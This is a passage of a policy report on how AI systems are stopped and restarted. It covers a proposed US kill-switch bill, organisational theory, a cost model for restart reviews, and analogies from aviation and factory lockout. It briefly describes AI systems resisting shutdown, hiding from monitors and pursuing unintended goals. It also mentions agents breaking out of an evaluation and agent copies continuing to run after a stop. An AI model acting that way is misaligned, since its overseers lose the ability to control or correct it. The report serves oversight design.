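The United States has no federal law of this kind. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would create one by giving the Secretary of Homeland Security powers to use through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at market cloud prices, and would apply to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A hospital that only rents a model would not be covered.

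Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider but need not adopt a graduated scheme that begins with slowing a system or disabling one capability. The options include moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This is the only part of the bill that deals with keeping a service running.

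The emergency power takes effect when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The four kinds are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage; a system hiding from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order must be proportionate to the incident.

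The bill lets the Secretary issue an order even if the developer's own controls still work. Interference and concealment do involve an attack on such controls, but the Secretary could also issue an order against a system that caused $100 million of damage while its off switch worked perfectly. The proportionality requirement might restrain an order against a company that had already shut its system down. The Secretary can't act on a mere risk, because the bill requires an incident that has already happened. Supporters sometimes describe the power more broadly. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an op-ed supporting the bill, mentions an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event".

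A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users as far as practical, and confirm that it has complied. The government checks compliance through an audit or inspection. Ordinary violations carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher maximum, 25 days of violations would cost $500 million, which is a year's revenue for the smallest company the bill covers.

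The bill sets no time limit on an order, no conditions for lifting it and no procedure for asking the Secretary to lift it. A company may petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition fails if there is no decision by then. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of its issue. These routes suit a company that thinks the order was wrong from the start. A company that accepts the order and finishes its repair in the third week has missed the petition deadline. It could still go to court, but the court would be reviewing an order that may have been right when it was issued. Presumably the Secretary can withdraw an order at any time, but the bill doesn't require it. Operators have no right to petition, though they may have the most to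 lose from a long stop.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it remains in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu will by then chair the House Democratic caucus, which improves the bill's chances next year.

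### The sponsors' case and the critics'

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsors argue that nothing requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working off switch, and that the government has no proper power to make them use it. They complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to halt Anthropic's models in June. Under a clear statute, the company would at least know which power was being used and where to appeal. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, adds the commercial argument that customers will trust agents with more if someone can stop them, just as brakes allow cars to go fast.

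The sponsors also present the bill as an answer to both of that summer's best-known incidents, but its text may cover neither. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the point is open. The safeguard bypass behind the June order against Anthropic doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident.

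Critics object mainly on security grounds. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that the required off switch would give attackers a way to take down banking or power systems that depend on AI. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The piece also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American agents that Washington can shut off, and it objects to the discretion the bill gives CISA.

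The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for models that run on the vendor's own servers, which are the bill's main focus. The vendor can already switch those off, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill leaves that switch with the vendor, giving the government no access of its own. But if companies have to add a control where none existed, for example inside software that customers run themselves, they create a new target for attackers.

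TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that businesses that depend on a model could lose it overnight because of a government decision, and advises them to keep a second one ready. That advice covers the first days, but without a rule on lifting an order, a business can't tell whether it needs a substitute for a week or permanently, which would require different contracts and staffing.

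A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government act earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". A restart rule is more necessary when the government stops development based on a prediction, because there may be no damage or fault to fix, only a forecast that officials must at some point revise.

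### Who decides when there is no rule

If a company stopped the system on its own initiative, it can most likely decide for itself whether to resume, because none of the seven laws requires it to ask permission and a company may generally do what the law doesn't forbid. This applies to an operator's suspension and a vendor's corrective action in the EU, and to the stops that vendors carry out themselves in Vietnam and China.

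An operator can refuse to restart an AI system, but it can bring back a rented model only if the vendor supplies it. Neither party has to show the other any evidence. The vendor may assume that the operator will test the repaired system before relying on it, while the operator takes the vendor's announcement as proof that it has already been tested. In the EU, Perez notes, the law regulates dealings between these parties only through a chain of notifications, and nobody in the chain has to confirm even that a system has stopped.

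If a public authority ordered the stop, the company can't lawfully restart the system on its own judgement. The authority can presumably lift its order, but most of these laws give it no deadline, no test to apply and no duty to review the order, so nobody may end up making the decision. Officials who lift an order too early will answer for what follows, while operators and their customers are the ones harmed if it is lifted too late.

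Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, and that each order state the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them. Expiry would force officials to decide whether to renew an order, but an understaffed agency could let a justified order lapse, allowing a dangerous system to return by default. Stating the conditions and naming the certifier carries no such risk, and an authority could do both under its existing powers.

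## Theory of central and local decisions

The law mostly leaves the decision to restart a system to whoever stopped it, so operators and vendors have to settle for themselves at what level to make that decision. Economists and sociologists have argued since at least the 1940s over how centralized decisions should be in economies, firms and nuclear plants. In a restart, as in those settings, the people who know the local situation best can seldom see the wider effects of a decision.

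### The case for the person on the spot

The standard argument for local decisions comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's attack on central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among the people who deal with those circumstances. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week. Such knowledge can't be sent to a planner as statistics, because compiling statistics means treating unlike things as alike. Similarly, the hospital's nurse might know that refill requests pile up after a weekend, and that a patient who writes only "it's back" has a heart condition, while the vendor's engineers would see only a ranking score for the day.

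Hayek argued that the "man on the spot" needs more than local knowledge, because he also has to fit his decisions into a larger pattern. In a market, he can get the information he needs from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and a manufacturer can use less of it without knowing the cause. A clinic manager can't learn from a price that the vendor's fix has already failed at two other hospitals. Somebody has to tell her, and after that she can still make the decision herself. Hayek's argument therefore supports good notification as much as local authority.

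Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) reach a similar view in *Managing the Unexpected* by studying "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. In these organisations, decisions move to whoever knows most about the event, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe call this deference to expertise.

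The book's main example is an organisation that failed to do it. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres of brush at Cerro Grande. At three in the morning, with most of his crew exhausted and sent home, the man in charge asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said he would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven. When the office took up the request, its staff would not release a crew until someone declared that the fire had escaped, and the man in charge replied that he was trying to stop it from escaping. Help arrived at eleven, and the fire escaped at one. Two days later strong winds drove it into the town of Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. The total damage was about a billion dollars.

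The same fire also shows how local judgement can go wrong. The man in charge had rated the burn as low to moderate in complexity, using the wrong scale, which he had found on the internet. On the correct scale, it would have been moderate to high, and he was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn. A supervisor who had checked his rating might have stopped the burn before it began. But five federal agencies had failed to notice that the wrong scale was online, so a supervisor might well have used it too.

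### What local staff can't see

If the clinics share one configuration, a manager who restarts the sorting tool for her clinic may restart it for all of them, affecting people she never meets. Even an honest manager could lean towards an early restart, because she has to deal with the growing queue herself, while any harm from a bad ranking falls on patients and perhaps on the hospital's insurer.

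Some faults are also too rare for one site to notice. If a tool misplaces one urgent message in every 2,000 messages it handles, a clinic that receives 100 messages a day would have one such case about every three weeks, and would probably put it down to chance. A vendor serving 200 clinics of that size would learn of ten cases a day if the clinics reported them.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a critique by three safety engineers at MIT, uses the Zeebrugge ferry disaster to show how uncoordinated local decisions can lead to an accident. Different people decided the ship's design, the harbour's design, cargo loading, passenger handling and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it, but none of these people knew how their decision would combine with the others.

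They also doubt that aircraft carriers support as much local authority as admirers suppose. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may abort a landing, but sailors at that level cannot order a plane to land. Carriers are therefore good evidence for giving many people the power to stop an AI system, but no evidence for letting the same people restart it.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that local control can work better than central control even when coordination matters a great deal, so long as the local managers' interests are close enough. It models a firm with two divisions whose managers know their own conditions and care mostly about their own profits. If headquarters decides, each manager expects it to impose a compromise and exaggerates to pull the compromise his way. The more headquarters cares about coordination,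 the more they exaggerate. If the managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them listen to each other, because both lose if their choices clash.

In 1923, General Motors' president, Alfred Sloan, set up a technical committee where engineers from the divisions exchanged ideas, while each division's manager kept full control of his own operation. A hospital's AI committee could work the same way, telling every clinic what the others have seen and letting each make its own decision about restarting. This would not work for clinics that share a single switch, because one could not restart without the others.

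### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems need local and central control at once and can't have both. His theory of "normal accidents" grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, classifies systems by two properties. A system is complex if small failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody anticipated. It is tightly coupled if its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that a failure in one part quickly spreads to the next. An assembly line is neither, a dam is only tightly coupled, a university is only complex, and a nuclear plant is both.

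Complex systems need local discretion, because only the people working directly with the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. In tightly coupled systems there is no time to consult, and only people near the top can see the state of the whole system, so these systems need central control. Operators of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled have to use their own judgment and also follow central orders. Perrow saw no clear solution short of redesigning such systems, which would make them considerably less efficient, and found that managers of risky systems usually erred towards central control.

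Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because engineers can often loosen the connections between a system's parts without making the system useless. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake in one place before it causes a collision elsewhere.

The hospital's sorting tool is complex, because it can fail without any visible sign, but loosely coupled, because nurses can read messages in order of arrival for a few hours while someone investigates. By Perrow's reasoning, the clinic should therefore have a good deal of discretion. An AI agent that pays invoices through other companies' software is both complex and tightly coupled, since one bad instruction can set off a chain of transactions before anyone reviews it.

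The dilemma is less severe at a restart than during the accident itself. Tight coupling is a problem because events happen faster than people can respond, but a stopped system causes no new events, so the people responsible usually have time to combine the nurse's knowledge with the vendor's. The delay still has drawbacks, and the stop can also cause problems in other services that depend on the system.

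At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training and made things worse. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what they had missed and saved the plant from a full meltdown. This supports getting a second opinion, though that opinion did not have to come from a superior.

### How central authority weakens effort and distorts reports

Moving a decision upwards also changes how the people below behave. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a subordinate can put effort into investigating several possible projects and recommend one. His superior can investigate too. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, and his work may have been wasted. If she learns nothing, she approves his recommendation,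 because choosing blindly would be worse. He then has the real authority, although she has the formal right to refuse.

The subordinate's reward for investigating therefore depends on how likely the superior is to overrule him. If a risk board regularly substitutes its own remedy, an engineer has less reason to spend the night working out whether a rollback or a new filter would be safer. Giving him the final say restores that incentive, but he will make some decisions the board would not have made. Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors should delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, that involve unfamiliar problems, or on which they trust him. Superiors should keep decisions that have large effects on other parts of the organisation. Restarting a new kind of AI tool can both be unfamiliar and have large effects on others, so in some of the hardest cases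 their advice supports both delegating the decision and keeping it.

The risk of being overruled can make a subordinate's reports less complete, as well as reducing his effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ from his superior's may hold back what he knows, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. For example, a manager who expects the committee to keep the tool off for weeks may mention the vendor's successful tests and leave out the two odd rankings she saw at lunchtime.

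Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a superior does better to delegate a decision than to ask for a report and decide herself, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty about the situation. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that a difference in aims distorts reports far more than decisions. A manager who leans slightly towards early restarts will restart slightly too early if she decides. If she instead reports to a committee that decides, she slants the facts, the committee discounts her report, and both lose useful detail. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against the common compromise in which engineers propose a restart and a board may refuse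 it.

Dessein's result depends on the subordinate knowing everything relevant and the superior having no information of her own. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that without these assumptions, asking for reports can be better than delegating. The assumptions often fail in an AI incident. The nurse does not know what the vendor's update changed, the vendor has never seen the patients' messages, and the committee may know of a similar fault in another department. Whoever decides therefore has to rely on someone else's report.

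Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also tested the choice between central and local decisions in a laboratory. Their managers chose among three projects, and only the worker knew which one was best. Both sides wanted the same project in three of four possible situations and opposite projects in the fourth. Managers often kept the decision, and they were not significantly more likely to give it up when interests were better aligned. Workers mostly told the truth and distorted their messages mainly when interests clashed. Central decisions may therefore lose less information than the theory predicts, at least in a simple game where the worker, unlike an engineer explaining his own mistake, has nothing to fear from the truth.

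### When a review is worth the wait

These theories identify what matters without saying how much. A simple calculation can help with a particular restart.

Let p be the chance that a fix is faulty after the local staff have done their own checks, and H the harm that would follow if it is. An operator that restarts at once has an expected loss of p × H. An operator that first sends the fix for review pays for the extra downtime, at D dollars an hour for T hours. It also still suffers from the faults that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches a share c of faults, the expected loss with a review is D × T + p × H × (1 − c). Review is therefore cheaper when

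p × H × c > D × T

The left side is the harm a review can be expected to prevent and the right side is what the wait costs.

Suppose, using invented figures for the hospital, that each hour without message sorting costs $2,000, including nurses' overtime and the risk to patients whose urgent messages wait. A 12-hour review therefore costs $24,000. A faulty fix would do $1,000,000 of harm, and a reviewer catches 60% of faults.

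The vendor's fix is new and based on a hurried diagnosis, so p might be 5%. A review then prevents $30,000 of expected harm (0.05 × $1,000,000 × 0.6) and costs $24,000, so it is worth the wait. If the vendor instead rolls back to last week's version, which worked acceptably for months, p might be 0.5%. The review then prevents only $3,000 of expected harm, and the clinic should restart without it. With these figures, the review is worth the wait when p is above 4%.

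The governance committee next meets in nine days. Keeping the tool off until then would cost $432,000 in downtime, so waiting for the committee's review would be worthwhile only if the fix were at least 72% likely to be faulty. Nobody should restart the tool with such a fix anyway. A committee that meets monthly can set policy for restarts, but it is hardly the right body to approve individual ones.

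An operator can also change some of the four quantities. Keeping a substitute ready lowers D, which makes waiting less harmful. The operator can lower H by restarting in one clinic first, so there is less need to wait. A reviewer raises c by checking for problems that the people who made the fix did not look for. A second engineer who reruns the same tests adds almost nothing, because p already takes those tests into account.

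### What happens when staff escalate everything

An organisation that has just had a bad restart may start requiring approval for every restart. Even if each review takes no longer than before, the wait for approval can become much longer because cases queue for review.

Suppose that one reviewer, on call around the clock, handles restarts for all of a hospital group's AI tools and can clear 20 cases a week, or one every 8.4 hours on average. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average time from submission to decision is

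1 / (capacity − arrivals)

which comes out in weeks if both are weekly rates. With 6 cases a week this is 1/14 of a week, or 12 hours. With 18 cases it is half a week, or 84 hours. Three times as many cases take seven times as long, because a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has little slack to clear the backlog after a few slow ones.

Suppose that the six cases are risky fixes and the other twelve are routine rollbacks, and that every tool has the same costs as message sorting. If only the risky fixes go to review, each review costs $24,000 and prevents $30,000 of expected harm. If all eighteen cases go to review, each review costs $168,000, which is more than the harm it prevents even for a risky fix. Over a week, the group would lose about $3 million to downtime to prevent $216,000 of expected harm.

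Escalating too often can make sense for each member of staff even when it badly harms the group, because most of the delay falls on other people. Raising the load from 17 cases a week to 18 adds about 560 hours of waiting in total, only 84 of which fall on the extra case. Escalating also gives staff some protection. If a restart goes wrong after approval, the approver shares the blame, while nobody is likely to investigate a rollback that waited three days for a signature.

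Giving risky cases priority makes review worth its cost again only if the reviewer drops a routine case as soon as a risky one arrives. A formula in Virtamo's lecture notes *Priority queues* gives the wait when the reviewer takes risky cases next but finishes the case in hand first. Risky cases then take about 19 hours, which costs $38,400, more than the $30,000 that reviewing them saves.

| Arrangement | Hours for a risky case | Hours for a routine case | Downtime cost of a risky case, against $30,000 saved |
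|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 6 risky cases go to review | 12 | 0 | $24,000 |
| All 18, in order of arrival | 84 | 84 | $168,000 |
| All 18, risky cases taken next | 19 | 116 | $38,400 |
| All 18, risky cases interrupt routine ones | 12 | 120 | $24,000 |
| All 18, with a second reviewer | 10.5 | 10.5 | $21,000 |

Queue-jumping moves the delay to the routine cases, which then wait five days for a review that was not worth even a 12-hour wait. It also works only while few cases count as urgent. Any manager whose tool is down can find a reason to call the case urgent, and if 15 of the 18 cases have priority, their average delay rises back to nearly 34 hours, even if they can interrupt other reviews. Someone also has to sort the cases before they are reviewed. If staff can recognise a routine rollback well enough to put it at the back of the queue, they can probably recognise it well enough to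 restore the service without asking.

Hiring a second reviewer works much better than rearranging the queue, as the last row of the table shows. But each rollback would still cost the group $21,000 in downtime to prevent $3,000 of harm, and the group would also have to pay the reviewer.

An overloaded reviewer might instead work faster and check less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior approves her subordinates' recommendations more often when she has more subordinates and when the decision is more urgent. Faster reviews would shorten the queue but lower c. If the reviewer caught only 10% of faults, a review of a risky fix would prevent $5,000 of harm instead of $30,000, and the file would still show that someone had approved the fix.

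Some practitioners worry more about the opposite mistake. In DRJ's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*, Nikita Saran, a crisis manager at Microsoft, calls under-escalation "consistently the costlier failure mode", without giving data. In the hospital example, under-escalation costs less. Skipping the review of a risky fix costs $6,000 on average, while reviewing a routine rollback costs $21,000. But if the possible harm were $10 million, skipping the review of the risky fix would cost $276,000, and even the rollback would be worth reviewing. Saran's claim may well be right for the events she describes, which are serious enough to need executives and have a large H, but that doesn't mean staff should escalate every incident in case it becomes one. The rule also supports her advice that organisations set their thresholds before an incident, when nobody has a growing queue to deal with.

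### What the rule leaves out

The rule converts every harm into dollars and averages over the possible outcomes. A hospital can make up for lost hours with overtime, but it can't undo a death, and many people would refuse to treat a 5% chance of a death as equivalent to a certain loss of one-twentieth of the dollar value assigned to a death. The rule also ignores the value of waiting for new information. By the next morning, for example, the vendor might know whether its fix worked elsewhere. One response is to require review whenever a faulty restart could kill someone, regardless of the expected losses. That is sensible only if downtime can't kill anyone either. In the hospital it might, because a message about chest pain could wait too long in an unsorted inbox.

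The rule gives the right answer only if H includes harm to outsiders. If the manager counts only the $200,000 that a faulty restart would cost the clinic, she correctly calculates that a review would prevent $6,000 of harm to the clinic and restarts at once, although the review would prevent $30,000 of harm in total. This difference is the strongest reason for not leaving some restart decisions to local managers, and reviewers who are paid to keep the service running would not solve the problem.

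People who have just repaired something also tend to believe that it works. If the manager puts p at 2% when the truth is 5%, she skips a worthwhile review. The planners at Cerro Grande made several misjudgements, all of which underestimated the difficulty. The Google Home team restarted its release in 2017 believing a wrong diagnosis. An organisation can correct for this by using its record of how often similar fixes have failed instead of the responder's estimate. A new kind of AI system has no such record, which is a reason to be more cautious in its first year than later.

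Finally, engineers who expect a review may test more thoroughly. Reviews would then prevent faults that no reviewer ever sees, and the rule would understate their value. Aghion and Tirole find that oversight weakens effort, but they restrict that finding to cases where nobody knows the right action in advance. Where both sides know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, they agree that closer checking improves behaviour.

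The effect of a restart review may therefore depend on whether the organisation has written down its conditions for restoring service. If a rollback needs 300 clean test results and a named nurse's agreement, the engineer knows what the reviewer will look for and has good reason to do the work properly. If the reviewer can refuse for any reason, the engineer may do the minimum and let the reviewer find the problems. But people write conditions with earlier faults in mind, so the conditions can miss new ones. The changes that made Claude Code worse passed Anthropic's tests, and a reviewer who checked only the test results would have approved them.

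## How aviation, factories, power grids and stock exchanges restart after a stop

Industries that run dangerous equipment have long had written rules for when it can restart and who decides. In aviation a regulator decides, and in machine maintenance the worker who serviced the machine does. Power companies share the decision with a regional coordinator, and American stock exchanges resume trading after a set time.

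### The regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, the second three days earlier. The agency acted on signs that the crashes might share a cause, before it knew the cause. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) explains that the law it used requires the agency to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately and to give it priority where practicable. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no comparable duty.

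The fault was in a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when a sensor shows it pointing too high. A single faulty sensor could make it do this repeatedly. Boeing's new software compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It also limits MCAS to one push per event, weak enough for pilots to counter with the control column alone.

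Boeing then had to show that the redesigned aircraft was safe. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the main steps:

| Question | Evidence | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Can ordinary crews manage the workload? | Tests with crews from four airlines | December 2019 |
| Does the aircraft fly safely? | Certification flights by the FAA and Boeing | Week of 29 June 2020 |
| Does the software cope with failures? | Tests of failure conditions | 13 August 2020 |
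| Does the code contain the safety requirements? | Audits of how Boeing developed the software | 14 September 2020 |
| What training do pilots need? | Sessions with airline pilots, run by the American, Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities | 22 September 2020 |
| Does the design meet the regulations? | FAA review of Boeing's final documents | 17 November 2020 |

The FAA had approved the original design, so it also asked a board of people with no part in that approval to check the new one. The members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA itself. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the agency resolved every problem the board wanted fixed before the aircraft returned to service, and the board was satisfied with the results. The public sent in about 230 submissions, some asking the FAA to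 remove MCAS. The FAA kept it because the aircraft can still fly and land safely when MCAS fails.

The FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. Before flying each aircraft again, airlines had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight. Pilots also needed new training under programmes approved by the FAA. The FAA therefore approved the design, while airlines did the work on each aircraft. Its decision covered only American carriers and American-registered aircraft, and it told other countries' authorities that they had to make their own decisions.

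When the new software switches MCAS off in flight, MCAS stays off until mechanics have dealt with the fault on the ground.

### Giving the task back to Boeing

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Boeing's own employees used to issue many of these on the FAA's behalf. In November 2019 the agency told Boeing it would issue all the certificates for the MAX itself. Boeing was still building aircraft it couldn't deliver, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2019) expected 386 of them in storage by the end of the year. The FAA explained that it had not considered such a backlog when it delegated the task. Its letter, quoted by AIN (2019), also set conditions for returning the task to Boeing, including "fully functional quality control and verification processes". In 2022 the FAA also took over the certificates for the 787 because of problems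 with production quality.

The FAA returned the task of issuing certificates to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, findings on production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the task for all aircraft of both models, more than six and a half years after the FAA had taken it away for the MAX.

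Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing's judgement, since the same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks. The test was still imperfect because Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and the announcement includes no figures. A hospital group that had taken restart decisions away from its clinics could copy the method by letting clinic staff decide every second case. It would need many cases, because if one rollback in 200 goes wrong, a hundred cases would probably include no failure on either side.

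### The 787, and returning without a known cause

A regulator can also let a fleet fly again before anyone knows what went wrong. On 16 January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after lithium-ion batteries on two aircraft leaked flammable liquid and gave off heat and smoke. The grounding order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), required airlines to modify the battery system, or take other action, using a method approved by the manager of the agency's Seattle office. It thus specified which official's approval airlines needed to resume flights. None of the binding AI provisions in Perez's survey names such an official.

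The FAA (2013) allowed the Boeing 787 to return to service in April, although American and Japanese investigators had not yet determined the cause of the battery failures. Boeing and the agency had listed every potential cause and agreed on three layers of protection. Changes to the battery made a cell less likely to fail, insulation made a failing cell less likely to set off the next, and a sealed steel enclosure would carry the heat and gas of any remaining failure out of the aircraft. The work cost about $465,000 per aircraft. The FAA skipped the usual public comment beforehand because the grounding was so costly for airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation says the grounding lasted three months.

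The protection seems to have worked. In January 2014 one battery cell overheated on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport, and the failure did not spread to the other cells. The cause evidently remained, but it now did much less harm.

The FAA's approach is a useful middle course between Google's habit of restoring service first and NIST's advice to fix root causes first. Like the Google Home team, the FAA allowed a return without knowing the cause, but it required limits on the harm another failure could do. The hospital could do the same by requiring nurses to read every message within two hours, whatever its rank. If the sorting went wrong again for an unknown reason, a patient with chest pain would wait at most two hours for a nurse to read the message, provided the clinic had enough nurses to keep to the rule.

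Aviation regulators can hold restoration authority because they have a clear standard to test against. American rules require an airliner to be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure. AI services have no equivalent standard, and outside a few areas, such as driverless cars, no regulator approves them before use. Vendors also change their systems far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so an approval might be out of date within weeks. Few AI faults could justify a twenty-month review, though AI is easier in one respect. Copies of a model are even more alike than aircraft of one type, so a fix that works on one copy should work on the rest.

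### Hornbeck and the blanket stop

The FAA could ground every MAX because every MAX had the same software. A stop that covers every site is harder to defend when the sites differ. A federal court in New Orleans considered this objection in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* in 2010.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. The Interior Department then suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck, which runs supply boats for the rigs, sued. In June the judge asked whether one dangerous aeroplane makes all aeroplanes dangerous, and he blocked the suspension because the department had not adequately explained why one rig's failure made all the others dangerous.

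The comparison doesn't entirely help his case, because the danger found in one MAX did turn out to exist in all of them. Drilling rigs, however, have different owners, crews and equipment. The department's best reply was that the well was still leaking and nobody yet knew why its safety equipment had failed, so nobody could tell which other rigs had the same weakness. That is a good reason for a blanket stop in the first weeks, provided the authority uses the time to investigate.

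In July the department issued a new suspension based on a rig's equipment instead of water depth. It lifted this suspension in October for companies that met new safety rules, but drilling did not resume because each well still needed a permit. At the end of February 2011, the department granted the first permit for the kind of work it had suspended, days after the same judge had ordered it to decide on other delayed applications. Lifting an order may therefore achieve little if the work needs a second approval that has no deadline.

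An AI fault can resemble either case. If a vendor's overnight update breaks message sorting, every hospital that received it probably has the fault, as with the MAX. If the trouble comes from one hospital's settings, switching the tool off for everyone harms patients elsewhere for no benefit. If the vendor doesn't know at first which it is, it could stop the tool everywhere and let each hospital resume using it as soon as checks there show no fault, even before the repair is ready.

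### The worker's own lock

In factories, the person a restart could injure decides when a machine's power can be restored. Before a mechanic reaches into a machine, he cuts off its power and puts his own lock on the switch. Under the lockout rule from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, each lock must identify the employee who attached it, and normally only that employee may remove it. When a team works on the machine, each member adds a lock to a shared device, so the power stays off until the last person has finished.

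Before removing the locks, workers check that no tools are left inside, the parts are intact and everyone is clear. They must also warn the people who use the machine before it starts. For a trial run, workers clear the machine, remove the locks and run it, then cut the power and lock it again if there is more to do. This prevents the machine from returning to service just because nobody switched it off after a successful test.

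The rule also covers a worker who goes home with his lock still on the switch. The employer may remove the lock after verifying that he has left the site and making all reasonable efforts to contact him. It must make sure he knows the lock is gone before he starts work there again. An AI incident plan that gives one named person a veto needs a similar clause for nights and holidays.

Lockout works because the mechanic knows better than anyone whether his hands are clear, and he is the one who gets hurt if he is wrong. The hospital's nurse is in a weaker position, because she can't be sure from one inbox that the ranking is right, and the harm falls on patients. The patients can't hold the lock, since most won't know that a model sorts their messages. Lockout shows that nobody is inside the machine, but an AI operator also needs to know whether the repair has worked.

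Still, an operator could borrow part of the lockout procedure. A clinic that has switched off its sorting tool could hold a software lock that neither the vendor nor the IT department can release, so that nobody could restart the tool while nurses were halfway through the backlog. The lock would have to actually prevent a restart. OSHA distinguishes locks from tags, the labels that warn people not to touch a switch, and cautions that tags provide no physical restraint and may give a false sense of security. A chat message asking colleagues to leave the tool off would have the same weakness.

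AI agents make isolation harder. Perez argues that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Machines with several power sources pose the same problem, so the lockout rule requires workers to isolate every source, release any stored energy and verify that the machine is de-energized before they begin. For an agent, the equivalent would be to withdraw its passwords, cancel its scheduled tasks, find any copies and then check that nothing is still running.

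### A stop that stays stopped

European Union machinery rules (2026) require an emergency stop to stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. Starting the machine takes a separate deliberate action, although a machine in automatic mode may restart itself if this creates no hazard.

Software, by contrast, often restarts on its own. Many online services run under supervising programs that restart whatever crashes, so an engineer who kills a misbehaving agent may find it running again seconds later. A vendor's routine update can also turn a disabled feature back on. A stop that holds until a named person releases it would prevent both, and it is probably the easiest measure for AI operators to copy from older industries.

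The same rules cover driverless mobile machines. A supervisor may start one remotely only when its protective devices are working and he can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. A vendor would not meet this standard if it switched a hospital's sorting tool back on without being able to see how the tool ranks that hospital's messages.

### Power grids and the plan approved in advance

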